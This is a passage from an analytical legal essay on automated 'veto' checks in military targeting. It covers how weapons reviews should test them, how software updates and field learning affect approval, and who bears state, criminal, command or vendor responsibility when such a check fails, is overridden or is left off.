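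To assess missed dangers, reviewers need error rates for the conditions in which the force expects to fight. Buchan gives the example of an armed robot vehicle that tells fighters from civilians accurately at low speed in good weather, but much less accurately when moving fast over rough ground in bad weather. Reviewers could give commanders a checklist that limits the vehicle to suitable conditions. They could do the same for a veto, for example by telling commanders not to rely on it in smoke. Buchan also warns that a neural network may score well in tests for reasons its developers can't explain, so its compliance with the law may be "more luck than judgement".

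A narrowly legal review might ignore false blocks, in which the veto stops a lawful strike. IHL never obliges a force to attack, so a false block does not normally breach it, and Article 36 doesn't require reviewers to assess a weapon's efficiency or weigh its benefits against its drawbacks. But planners need to know how many lawful strikes a veto stops to judge whether it is feasible. Goussac and Liivoja describe the legal review as one part of a wider decision that also draws on technical, operational and ethical advice. That advice could cover false blocks, but it would be simpler to test the veto on lawful targets during the legal review as well, and record the rate of false blocks alongside the rate of unlawful strikes it fails to stop.

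Some false blocks raise legal questions. Suppose a missile wrongly detects a red cross and steers towards a nearby field, where displaced families have put up tents since the last map update. The veto has turned a lawful strike into one that kills civilians. Reviewers could require crews to choose and check an alternative impact point before launch, or require engineers to make the warhead disarm itself when the veto acts. They would also need to know what the missile does by default when a sensor fails or an enemy jams the data link, and whether that suits the places where the force will use the missile.

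Buchan notes that hackers could reprogram an AI system, or that someone could alter a school bus so that the system mistakes it for a military vehicle. A veto might be just as vulnerable to deliberate interference, and a hidden fault could be worse than an obvious one because officers would keep trusting the check. Reviewers could also ask whether anyone can disable the veto without the crew noticing.

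A veto's performance depends heavily on data that reviewers never see. They may approve a program that checks targets against a list of hospitals, and a year later it may still use that list even though several hospitals have moved. The outdated files behind the Minab strike show how serious this can be. A useful approval would therefore cover both the code and how staff maintain the list. It might require the software to report "not checked" when the list is more than 30 days old.

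Finally, reviewers would examine how the veto changes its users' behaviour. Klonowska argues that software can become integral to a decision that a person formally makes, because people defer to machines and lose skills they no longer practise. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS, a draft by the group of government experts that negotiates on autonomous weapons, says states should try to mitigate such deference, known as automation bias. It also calls for realistic testing, understandable interfaces, and training in what a system can and cannot do. Reviewers could test whether officers verify targets less carefully once the veto is in place, and whether they release blocked strikes without reading the reason for the block.

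Buchan would have reviewers restrict or even prohibit an AI system if technical experts cannot satisfy them that it is explainable, predictable and secure. That is prudent for a weapon that selects targets, but rejecting a doubtful veto may leave the same missile in service with no check. Reviewers could instead approve the veto on condition that staff verify every target as if there were no veto. But they should reject a veto that makes the missile more dangerous, for instance by sending it somewhere unpredictable.

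### Updates and learning systems

A legal review when a force adopts a missile may be enough for its steel casing, but software keeps changing. Goussac and Liivoja compare buying military AI to buying a service, because the supplier has to keep modifying the system so that it stays safe and effective. In an interview with the University of Amsterdam (2026), Klonowska said that militaries usually cannot test updated AI systems adequately, and that a small change in code can have big consequences. Klonowska's doctoral thesis, *Techno-legal tinkering in war* (2026), adds that the promise of gradual improvement can hide a system's inherent shortcomings.

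States and lawyers mostly agree that a large enough change requires a new review, but they draw the line in different places. Britain reviews a system again after any change in its use or capability. In the US Army, a substantial change to a weapon's intended use or expected effects invalidates the original legal opinion. Buchan would require a new review after a "material" change, such as turning software that defends a state's own networks into software that attacks the enemy's, but not after making a drone lighter to save fuel. The table applies these tests to a machine veto.

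| Change | New review? |
|---|---|
| A lighter processor runs the same program equally fast | No |
| Staff add new hospitals to the list by the approved procedure | Probably not |
| Engineers retrain the emblem detector on new images | Probably, because it may now block different strikes |
| A force moves a detector approved for desert use to a city | Probably, because the expected use has changed |
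| Engineers turn an advisory alert into a veto | Yes, because the software can now stop a strike |
| The missile now continues, rather than turning away, when it loses its data link | Yes |

Retraining is the most awkward case because a force may need the new version at once. McKee and Colclough describe a scenario from a 2025 symposium in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks and friendly sensors no longer recognise the tanks. The force wants to update its software within hours, but the Army's lawyers review weapons at a central office. A veto could need an equally urgent update if an enemy began to cover hospital emblems with a pattern that the detector misread. Each day of review might then leave hospitals unprotected, but a rushed update might make the detector miss emblems it used to recognise.

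A system that learns during operations is even harder to review, because it can change without anyone issuing an update. Suppose a veto program counts each override as an error and becomes less likely to block similar strikes. In one month, officers override 40 blocks, 10 of them mistakenly because they are in a hurry. The program learns from all 40, so it is no longer the version the lawyers approved, and it begins to allow strikes on some buildings that it should protect.

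The simplest answer is to stop the program from learning in the field. Engineers can collect the overrides, have people examine them, retrain the program on the correct ones, and test the new version before releasing it. Similarly, under the experts' draft *Rolling text*, states should ensure that an autonomous weapon cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters, including through real-time learning, without human intervention. States could also let a veto learn only to become stricter. It could not then approve a strike it would previously have stopped, but it may block so many lawful strikes that officers start to override it by habit.

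Others would review weapons more often, or while planning an operation. Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service. Buchan thinks Article 36 requires states to respond only to material changes, not to review weapons continuously. Vestner and Borgesano see a possible model in Germany, where lawyers review cyber tools as an operation is planned and combine the review with the duty of precaution. This approach would suit a veto well, because planners could judge the current version of the software against the targets they intend to strike.

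McKee and Colclough suggest that the US Army let legal advisers in military units do preliminary reviews. Alternatively, the central office could approve a basic system and leave modifications to lawyers in theatre. They would also consider a faster central board that used AI to screen and prioritise cases. Local review would help with urgent corrections, but the lawyers would work beside commanders who wanted the new version, and might have no engineer to consult. A reasonable compromise would let local lawyers approve changes that make a veto stricter, and reserve for the central office any change that lets more strikes through.

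The campaign group Article 36 (2016) drew on other regulatory systems to suggest new evidence of harm as another trigger for review. A force would then review its veto again after any strike on a protected site that the veto had failed to stop, even if nobody had changed the software. This would catch problems caused by changes on the battlefield. The group also favoured involving independent bodies in enforcement, which would be difficult while states keep their reviews secret.

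### How a review affects the duty of precaution

Articles 36 and 57 apply to different decisions. Suppose an air force has two similar missiles and only one has an emblem detector. Reviewers can approve both, because crews can use either lawfully. Article 36 does not prohibit the plain missile or its purchase merely because a safer one exists. When planners later choose a missile for a strike near a hospital, Article 57 requires them to take all feasible precautions, so the detector becomes relevant.

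The legal review of a machine veto may produce much of the evidence for a duty to use it. Arguing for that duty requires showing that the check is available, would make mistakes less likely, and would impose little burden. The review file may show that the force owns a working emblem detector, how often it missed emblems in tests, and how long it took to run. A military that had this information and left the detector off could hardly claim not to know whether the detector worked.

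Legal approval of a machine veto would be much weaker evidence that it works than the test results. Reviewers decide whether using the veto would be lawful, and they might approve a detector that never recognised anything, since it would leave the missile exactly as lawful as before. Even good test results may not show that a veto prevents more harm than an alert, unless the testers also measured how officers respond to each.

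The results also matter more if they reach the people who plan attacks, because commanders are legally judged by the information available to them. Buchan wants reviewers to pass on guidance that helps commanders use a system lawfully. If reviewers advise that a detector is reliable in daylight over open ground, a commander who switches it off in those conditions will need a good reason. Guidance can also protect a commander. If reviewers found the detector unreliable in snow, ignoring it in a snowstorm may be reasonable, provided the commander verifies the target another way.

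A government that fears a duty to use vetoes might decline to study them, or might test them only informally and keep no record. Article 36 cannot prevent this, because it requires states to review new weapons but not to develop them. Gross worries that a strict duty to use accurate weapons would discourage states from buying them, and the same concern applies to testing.

The incentive to avoid testing is probably weak when the tests are cheap. A state that adds a detector to a missile must review the modified missile anyway, and a commander cannot plead ignorance of something a simple test would have revealed. Secrecy also reduces the risk that a review will be used against the state, though it keeps the evidence from victims and courts. Testing can also help a government's legal defence. If trials show that a final veto wrongly blocks one lawful strike in five, the government has a much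 stronger case for choosing an alert instead than if it had never run them.

The risk is greater for an expensive veto with uncertain benefits. If every successful prototype became compulsory, governments would have a good reason to stop building them. A defence ministry might also reasonably fear that critics would quote its best test result and ignore the conditions in which the system failed. Lawyers can reduce that fear by treating a favourable review as evidence about particular conditions, and by accepting a well-documented decision not to use the veto in others.

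### A recommended standard for reviews

Galliott and Scholz want to use weapons reviews to spread their design. They suggest that the ability to recognise protected objects and prevent attacks on them "might form a recommended standard". States would share technical data and algorithms, which would make the technology cheaper and let poorer states adopt it. Open access would also put moral pressure on arms companies that ignored it. Galliott and Scholz find a precedent in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, in which states reserved the right to reach further understandings as science improved their weapons.

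A mandatory standard would go beyond Article 36, because a missile does not become unlawful just by lacking an emblem detector. A recommended standard is easier to reconcile with the text. Reviewers of each new guided missile could ask whether it can recognise protected emblems and, if it can't, record the reason. A good reason would be that the warhead is too small to carry a camera. If the only reason is that nobody asked the manufacturer, that would be inadequate and might embarrass the state if the missile later hit a marked hospital.

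If a detector's code were published, an enemy could practise on it until they found a pattern it always missed. Galliott and Scholz reply that exposure to such countermeasures improves security, and they want public images of emblems in realistic conditions so that engineers can keep testing their systems. Their argument is more convincing for the test images than for a missile's exact software. States could share the images and a common way of reporting errors but keep their own software secret. The standard should also require figures for how often the veto wrongly blocks an attack, because otherwise a missile that turned away from everything could score well.

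Any such standard would be voluntary for now. The experts' draft encourages states to exchange review practices, but it covers only autonomous weapons, and most of its provisions on reviews use the word "should". In November 2026, opposition from arms producers including the United States and Russia led to a weakened agreement that left open whether future measures would be binding, the broadcaster Channel NewsAsia reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). A voluntary standard would also reach few weapons at first, because few states are known to conduct reviews. The states that do could start without a treaty by adding a question about emblem detection to their existing reviews.

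## Who answers when a veto fails, is overridden or is absent

After a strike goes wrong, investigators may have the file from the machine veto's legal review, its settings on the day, and its log of the strike. These records might help convict or clear a commander, or show that the state owes compensation. A state can breach the duty of precaution through its soldiers' carelessness even if none of them has committed a war crime, so lawyers have to assess state responsibility and individual criminal responsibility separately.

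### State, individual and superior responsibility

Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything the members of its armed forces do, and liable to pay compensation "if the case demands". The general rules on state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, lead to much the same result. Zigane's *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?* explains that under these rules the conduct must be attributable to the state and must breach one of its international obligations. Armed forces are part of the state, so whatever they do with AI counts as the state's conduct.

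A claimant therefore doesn't have to identify a guilty officer or show that anyone meant to harm civilians. Proving the breach is harder because Article 57 requires feasible precautions, not success. The claimant has to identify a precaution that the force should have taken and didn't.

A state can also be responsible for knowingly helping another state break the law. Supplying an ally with a safeguard is unlikely to qualify, but continuing to send target data that the supplier knew was wrong might.

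Enforcement is weak. Article 91 does not give victims a court where they can bring a claim. Zigane points out that states owe compliance with the basic rules of IHL to the whole international community, so any state may invoke a breach and respond with lawful measures, such as stopping arms exports or cutting off access to digital infrastructure. But alliances and trade make states reluctant to do so.

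Individuals can be responsible at the same time as the state, and *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* describes the two forms of responsibility as complementary. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), does not include failing to take feasible precautions among the war crimes that the court can try. It does include intentionally directing attacks against civilians, civilian objects or hospitals, and launching an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. Planners who never look at a current map and destroy a school have probably breached Article 57, but prosecutors would still have to prove one of the listed crimes.

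Article 30 of the Statute makes that difficult. Unless a provision says otherwise, the accused must have acted with intent and knowledge. People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. They know of a circumstance if they are aware that it exists. The ICC's judges have read "will occur" as virtual certainty, so consciously taking a risk is not enough. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility if it negates the required intent or knowledge. An officer who honestly believes that a school is a barracks does not intend to attack a school. The article does not say that the mistake must be reasonable, though judges may not believe that an officer honestly made an absurd one.

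Chatham House, the London policy institute, gives the gravity of the label "international crime" as a reason for this strictness, since it weighs against convicting people who were not at fault. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia was somewhat less strict than the ICC because it accepted recklessness.

The ICC can normally try only crimes committed on a member state's territory or by a member state's nationals. The United States, Israel and Iran have not joined, so their forces are more likely to face discipline for a careless strike under national military law, which can punish neglect of duty without proof of intent. The US military said its 2015 attack on the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, was not a war crime because it was unintentional. Devitt reports that 12 of the 16 personnel involved received punishments such as removal from command, letters of reprimand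 and retraining.

Superiors can also be held responsible for what their subordinates do. Article 87 of the Protocol requires commanders to make sure that their forces know the law, and to prevent, suppress and report breaches. Under Article 86, superiors may face criminal or disciplinary responsibility if they had information that should have led them to conclude that a subordinate was committing or about to commit a breach, and did not take all feasible measures to stop it. Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes military commanders liable for their forces' crimes if they knew or should have known of them and failed to act. Civilian superiors are liable only if they knew of the crimes, or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them, and failed to act.

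Article 28 requires an underlying crime. If a crew bombs a school through an honest mistake, there may be no crime for the general to answer for, however badly the general organised the checks. Article 86 uses the wider term "breach", so it could allow a superior who tolerated poor verification to be disciplined.

The ICC may eventually have to apply these rules to AI. Its 2024 arrest warrants for Benjamin Netanyahu and Yoav Gallant allege that they were responsible, as civilian superiors, for intentional attacks on civilians in Gaza. *Netanyahu and Gallant ICC Arrest Warrants* (2024), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, describes the warrants as an opportunity for the court to examine AI-enabled attacks, but one that depends on many "ifs", including whether anyone enforces the warrants.

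### What an alert or silence proves

Lawyers assess precautions by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time. The best-known precedent is the case of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated the Norwegian province of Finnmark in 1944 because he expected Soviet forces to pursue him through it. The pursuit did not come. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him of that charge, because the situation as it appeared to him could honestly have led him to think the destruction necessary. This rule against hindsight does not excuse commanders for ignoring information they already had.

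A log can show when information arrived, but not always what the commander concluded from it. The check in the earlier example flags 8 of 10 mistaken strikes and 50 of 990 lawful ones, so about one alert in seven is correct. If a commander releases a flagged strike and it destroys a clinic, the log entry proves that there was reason for doubt, and a reasonable commander would have looked again if there was time. It does not prove that the commander knew the building was a clinic, because most such alerts are wrong. The entry could therefore help to establish the state's breach of Article 57 but fall well short of proving a war crime.

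A more detailed log entry is stronger evidence. An entry that reads only "alert sent" may show only that a message joined two hundred others in a queue. If the entry shows that the alert included a clear photograph of a red cross, and that the commander kept it open for 40 seconds before releasing the strike, it is hard to believe that they missed the emblem. A useful log would record what the screen displayed, how long it was open, who released the strike and why, and which versions of the software and hospital list were in use.

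Logs can also affect what superiors should have known. Suppose a general receives weekly summaries showing that one headquarters releases 95 percent of its held strikes within five seconds. The general may know nothing about any particular target, but has good reason to think that officers there are not reviewing the strikes.

When the check raises no alert, a commander may cite the lack of one as evidence of an honest mistake. In the same example, the check leaves 942 strikes unflagged, of which 2 are mistaken. The lack of an alert lowers the chance of a mistake from one in 100 to one in 471, so it is evidence in the commander's favour.

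But suppose an analyst has just reported seeing children at the building, and the commander thinks there is an even chance that it is a school. If the check's errors are independent of the analyst's, the absence of a veto lowers that chance only to about one in six. No reasonable commander would treat that as clearance for a strike that could wait. The absence of a veto also supports a defence only for the dangers that the check is designed to detect. If an emblem detector finds no red cross, that is no evidence that an unmarked building isn't a school.

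Miller, a US Army lawyer, writes in *Command Responsibility* that commanders must seek out reasonably available information and may not rely on assurances from superiors or subordinates when they should have known that these were unreliable. The same should apply when a program gives no warning. If a commander's guidance states that a detector fails in smoke, the commander cannot defend a strike on a burning district on the grounds that the detector gave no warning.

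In a criminal trial, a veto system's silence can support an officer's honest belief, even if relying on it was foolish. In a claim against the state for breaching its duty under Article 57, the reliance also has to be reasonable. The software may itself shift that standard. *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) cites Klonowska's observation that the design of algorithmic tools affects how reasonable targeting decisions are. If every headquarters comes to treat silence as clearance, an officer who does the same may look reasonable by comparison. Courts could resist this by asking how well the system had performed in tests, rather than how many officers trusted it.

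### Five cases

The table shows the likely result when a check fails, when a commander overrides it, and when nobody has switched it on. It applies to forces bound by Article 57 or its customary equivalent.

| Case | State | Commander or other individuals | Evidence that decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The check misses a danger and civilians die | Responsible if the force neglected another feasible precaution | Rarely a crime; discipline is likelier after repeated failures | Test results, earlier failures, what staff verified themselves |
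| The check correctly blocks and a commander overrides it | Probably responsible, unless the commander had good grounds | War crime with intent and knowledge; discipline for carelessness | Content of the alert, time spent on it, reason recorded |
| The check wrongly blocks and the override proves right | Usually not responsible | Usually no liability; discipline if the commander skipped the review | What the commander knew before the release |
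| The check wrongly blocks, officers obey, and soldiers or civilians die | Usually no breach of Article 57; national law may allow claims | Rarely liable; discipline for neglecting a review | Known rate of false blocks, who could override |
| The force owned a check and left it off | Responsible if using it was feasible | War crime only with intent and knowledge; discipline for neglect | Who left it off, when and why |

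When a check misses a danger, the closest existing comparison is a weapon that malfunctions. Miller considers a satellite-guided bomb that goes astray and hits a civilian building. The strike is probably not a violation, because the commander and pilot reasonably relied on the guidance. The comparison is imperfect because the bomb goes astray after people have verified the target, while a missed danger usually means that people got the target wrong too. If staff skipped their own verification because they expected the software to do it, the software's failure does not excuse them.

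The commander must then find out what went wrong. In Miller's view, a commander who keeps using the weapon despite the risk, without investigating the failure or reporting it to someone who can, could be criminally liable. Miller says a failure is unforeseeable only the first time, but that is too simple for software with a known error rate. A force that has read the test report can foresee that its check will miss two dangers in ten, even before the first miss. A second miss may have a different cause and so could still be unforeseeable. The better test is whether the force took account of the limits it knew about, and looked for the cause when the check performed worse than expected.

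If nobody can explain the program's output, an investigation may not find a cause. Miller thinks commanders would then have to severely restrict an autonomous weapon or stop using it. With a veto whose output nobody can explain, a commander could instead keep it running and have staff verify every target themselves, as with a veto that reviewers doubt.

An override of a correct block is the case most likely to lead to a conviction, but the commander's reasons matter. Suppose the check identifies a hospital and the commander releases the strike. If the commander knew that the hospital was working and had not lost its legal protection, the strike is a war crime. If they had an intelligence report that the enemy was storing rockets there under a false emblem, they may have made an honest mistake. The state may not have breached Article 57 either, if the commander checked the report as far as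 they could. If they released the strike without opening the alert, they were careless, and the likely consequences are discipline and state responsibility. Deliberately refusing to look would be worse, since a court might infer that the commander already knew what the alert would show.

Alerts about proportionality are weaker evidence against a commander. Suppose the software predicts 40 civilian deaths and labels the strike excessive. The ICC's Elements of Crimes, which help its judges interpret the Rome Statute, require the accused to have made the value judgement that the harm would be clearly excessive. The log could show that the commander knew the estimate, but not that they made that judgement, because they may have thought the target more valuable than the software rated it.

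A crew that fires after an override can also face questions. If its display showed that the system had identified a hospital, the crew will find it harder to say that it trusted the order. The officer who lifts the block should therefore send the crew the reason for the override along with permission to fire.

A commander who rightly overrides a mistaken check normally has nothing to answer for. But the rule against hindsight applies to good outcomes too. A commander who releases a strike without reading the check's result may have breached the duty to verify, even if the target turns out to be a real barracks, because that duty concerns what attackers do beforehand. No victim is likely to complain, but a force that wants its reviews to work would discipline that commander and praise one who recorded good reasons for a release.

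A history of false blocks also affects whether an override is reasonable. If 49 of the last 50 blocks were wrong, an officer has some reason to doubt the next one, but that alone doesn't justify ignoring it, particularly when a quick check would settle the matter. The commander who receives these figures has a stronger duty to have the program repaired before officers start overriding it by habit.

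Suppose a machine misidentifies a rocket launcher as an ambulance and blocks an attack on it. Officers accept the block, and the launcher then kills 20 people in a town and 3 soldiers nearby. The force has not breached Article 57, because it never made the attack. The enemy crew may have committed a war crime by firing at the town. If the force controlled the town, there may be a claim under Article 58 of the Protocol, which requires parties to take precautions, to the maximum extent feasible, to protect civilians under their control from the effects of military operations.

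National law may be more useful to the soldiers' families. In 2013 the UK Supreme Court allowed negligence claims over a friendly-fire death in Iraq to go ahead. Relatives argued that the Ministry of Defence should have equipped tanks with better technology for identifying friendly vehicles. A family might similarly argue that the ministry installed a veto with an unacceptable rate of false blocks. In the United States, by contrast, a 1950 Supreme Court decision prevents service members from suing the federal government for injuries arising from their service.

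These differences could make officers too ready to obey a block. An officer who overrides a block and hits a hospital is named in the record, while one who obeys a false block may never learn that anyone died as a result. To correct this, a force could also investigate blocks that officers obeyed, and protect officers who override a block after a proper review.

Finally, a force may have a check but leave it switched off. If using it was feasible, the state has breached Article 57. That alone doesn't make the officer who left it off a war criminal, because neglect doesn't amount to intending to attack civilians. A superior who routinely allowed it could face discipline. The review file, staffing records and messages about the decision would show whether the officer had a reason, such as an update that made the check unreliable.

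Switching off a check also stops the alerts that could later show what commanders knew. The system should therefore record when somebody disables the check or lowers its sensitivity, and require that person to give a reason.

Devitt describes a fatal accident in Arizona in 2018, when an experimental Uber car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road. Uber had turned down the car's safety settings because it considered them too sensitive and distracting to drivers, and it had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. The car sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for the driver, who had been using a phone. Prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber, but the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. A military inquiry that examined only the last officer's reaction to an alert would similarly miss the people who decided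 how late that alert would come.

### Developers, reviewers and vendors

A commander may have had no way to know that a check was defective, but the people who built, tested or approved it may have known. Corn (2016), in *Autonomous weapons systems*, proposes "procurement responsibility" for officials who put autonomous weapons into service. If the approval process was objectively insufficient to ensure that a weapon complied with the law, the official who approved it would answer for foreseeable violations. Corn argues that field commanders influence soldiers' judgment by training them, but cannot do the same with a machine that engineers have already programmed.

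Corn admits that existing law does not go this far. Superior responsibility depends on authority over subordinates, and a procurement official seldom commands the unit that uses the weapon. The case for shifting responsibility to such officials is also weaker for a veto than for an autonomous weapon, because a field commander still decides on the attack. But it is reasonable to hold an official accountable for certifying that a hospital detector works in snow when nobody has tested it in snow. National law could do that through discipline or offences of official misconduct, without treating the official as a commander.

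Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, want courts to extend existing doctrine. They would treat AI systems as "digital subordinates", so that commanders, developers, procurement officers and operators could all be held responsible as superiors. They would also hold people liable as accessories if they knowingly rely on AI in ways that make unlawful outcomes more likely. They reject strict liability, which would not require proof of fault.

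The proposal would reach people whom present law misses, but a program that overlooks a hospital is not much like a subordinate who commits a crime. The program has no intent or knowledge for a court to examine, and it only checks the attack rather than carrying it out. Calling everyone around it a superior could also blur differences in control, since an engineer who labelled training images has much less influence over a strike than the general who ordered the check turned off. The part about knowing reliance fits better because it depends on what a person understood and did. However, a standard based on making harm "more likely" seems to require less than the intent and knowledge required by the Rome Statute.

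The ICRC's *Contemporary accomplices?* (2026), a post on its law and policy blog, asks whether suppliers of AI targeting systems could be liable under the Rome Statute. Hassan and Osman, in *AI-Based Autonomous Weapons and Individual Criminal Responsibility*, think it highly likely that people who provide the means for crimes by autonomous weapons are responsible under Article 25(3)(c). That provision covers them only if they act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, and a vendor who sells a faulty hospital detector to make money doesn't have that purpose. Article 25(3)(d) may be easier to satisfy in some cases, because it covers people who intentionally contribute to a group's crime knowing that the group intends to commit it. An executive who disabled the detector at the request of officers planning to bomb hospitals could fall under either provision. The ICC can try the executive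 but not the company, because its jurisdiction covers only natural persons.

Vendors may be closer to the fighting than older arms makers were. SIPRI's *The military AI industry’s involvement in armed conflict* (2026) explains that suppliers must constantly monitor and update many AI products during use, and that forces without enough technical knowledge may depend on the suppliers' advice. Suppose a vendor's engineer sees that last night's update has made a veto miss half of all marked clinics. If the engineer warns the force, a commander who leaves the settings unchanged has to explain why. If the engineer says nothing, the commander may be able to plead ignorance honestly, and any inquiry should then examine the vendor's conduct.

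That engineer would rarely be criminally liable, because staying silent doesn't show that the engineer meant to help a crime or knew that anyone intended one. Civil claims are a more natural response, but they also face obstacles. A 1988 US Supreme Court decision protects military contractors from many claims over defective designs if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed dangers that it knew about and the government did not. The disclosure condition gives vendors a reason to report a veto's weaknesses.

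Contracts could also require vendors to report missed dangers and false blocks within a day, and to keep old versions of the software for investigators. The ICRC's *FAQ artificial intelligence in military domain* encourages technology companies to avoid contributing to violations and to reduce the risks their products pose to civilians, but a contract gives the armed force terms it can enforce. A contract does not transfer the state's duty to the vendor. In *Collaboration without over-reliance*, Bruun and Goussac (2026) warn that states may rely too heavily on industry to make military AI "lawful by design", and call for clear legal responsibilities.

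### Whether vetoes leave nobody responsible

Critics of autonomous weapons often warn of a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes deaths that would be a war crime if somebody had intended them. Bo accepts that accidents without intent or knowledge fall outside the definitions of war crimes. Heller replies that the same is true when a soldier kills civilians by mistake, and that the gap should worry people only if it is larger than the existing one.

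Bo answers that nobody should treat the existing gap as inevitable, and doubts that anyone can compare the two gaps cleanly, because modern targeting mixes human and machine decisions and a bad strike often follows from a chain of linked errors. Programmers choose the settings, workers label the data, and software shapes what an officer sees. Bo therefore proposes rethinking the main principles of the law on war crimes so that it addresses errors of the whole system.

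A machine veto leaves a smaller gap in responsibility than an autonomous weapon does. A person still plans and orders every strike, so a court can examine what that person knew and what precautions they took. But a veto also creates new excuses, all of which may be true. The commander can say the program did not block the strike, the reviewer can say the test data looked good, and the vendor can say the force used the program in the wrong conditions.

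Logs help with this because they show whether the program warned anyone and who released the strike. Chatham House notes more generally that digital technology can help to prove intent. But a log can't prove intent if there was none. If it shows that an officer read the alert, checked two other sources and still made an honest mistake, it clears the officer of a war crime. Better records therefore close only the part of the gap that comes from missing evidence, not the part that comes from the definition of the crime. State responsibility and military discipline can cover much of the rest, provided someone pursues them.

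The force that made the strike usually holds the logs, and may classify or delete them. Responsible Statecraft, an American foreign policy magazine, has published a call for compulsory disclosure of algorithms in reviews after strikes, and for independent investigators with binding access, modelled on international aviation rules. Those rules are an awkward model for criminal trials, because they make prevention the sole purpose of an accident investigation and protect some records from other uses. A state could run two inquiries, one to repair the veto and one to assign blame. Both would receive the automatic log, but what witnesses told the first would be protected, since people speak more freely when their words can't be used to convict them.

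Even with a complete log, the wrong person may be blamed. Devitt argues that people deserve moral blame only if they understood the situation, were able to intervene and were free to decide. Those who lacked information are not to blame unless they prevented themselves from getting it. An officer who has ten seconds for each held strike, cannot see the images and is under orders to keep the queue moving does not fully meet any of these conditions, but that officer's name will still be in the log. Devitt uses the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a failure they only partly controlled.

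Devitt writes that militaries like to blame civilian deaths on a few "bad apples", but can also "cook" good ones by putting them where they cannot decide well. Devitt sees Kunduz as an example of a crumple zone, because the military punished people involved in the attack while nobody at higher levels took responsibility for the human and technical systems behind it. Those punished included a general, so the blame did not stop with the aircrew. But Médecins Sans Frontières never got an answer when it asked who in the chain of command was ultimately responsible.

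Devitt suggests asking operators when they felt responsible, free to use their own judgment, and capable of deciding. A force could put these questions to officers in trials of a veto. If most of them said they did not feel free to keep a strike on hold, a wartime override would be poor evidence that the officer chose freely, and better evidence against whoever read the trial results and changed nothing. The log should therefore also record who set the time limit for reviews, how many officers were on duty, and who approved the program's settings.
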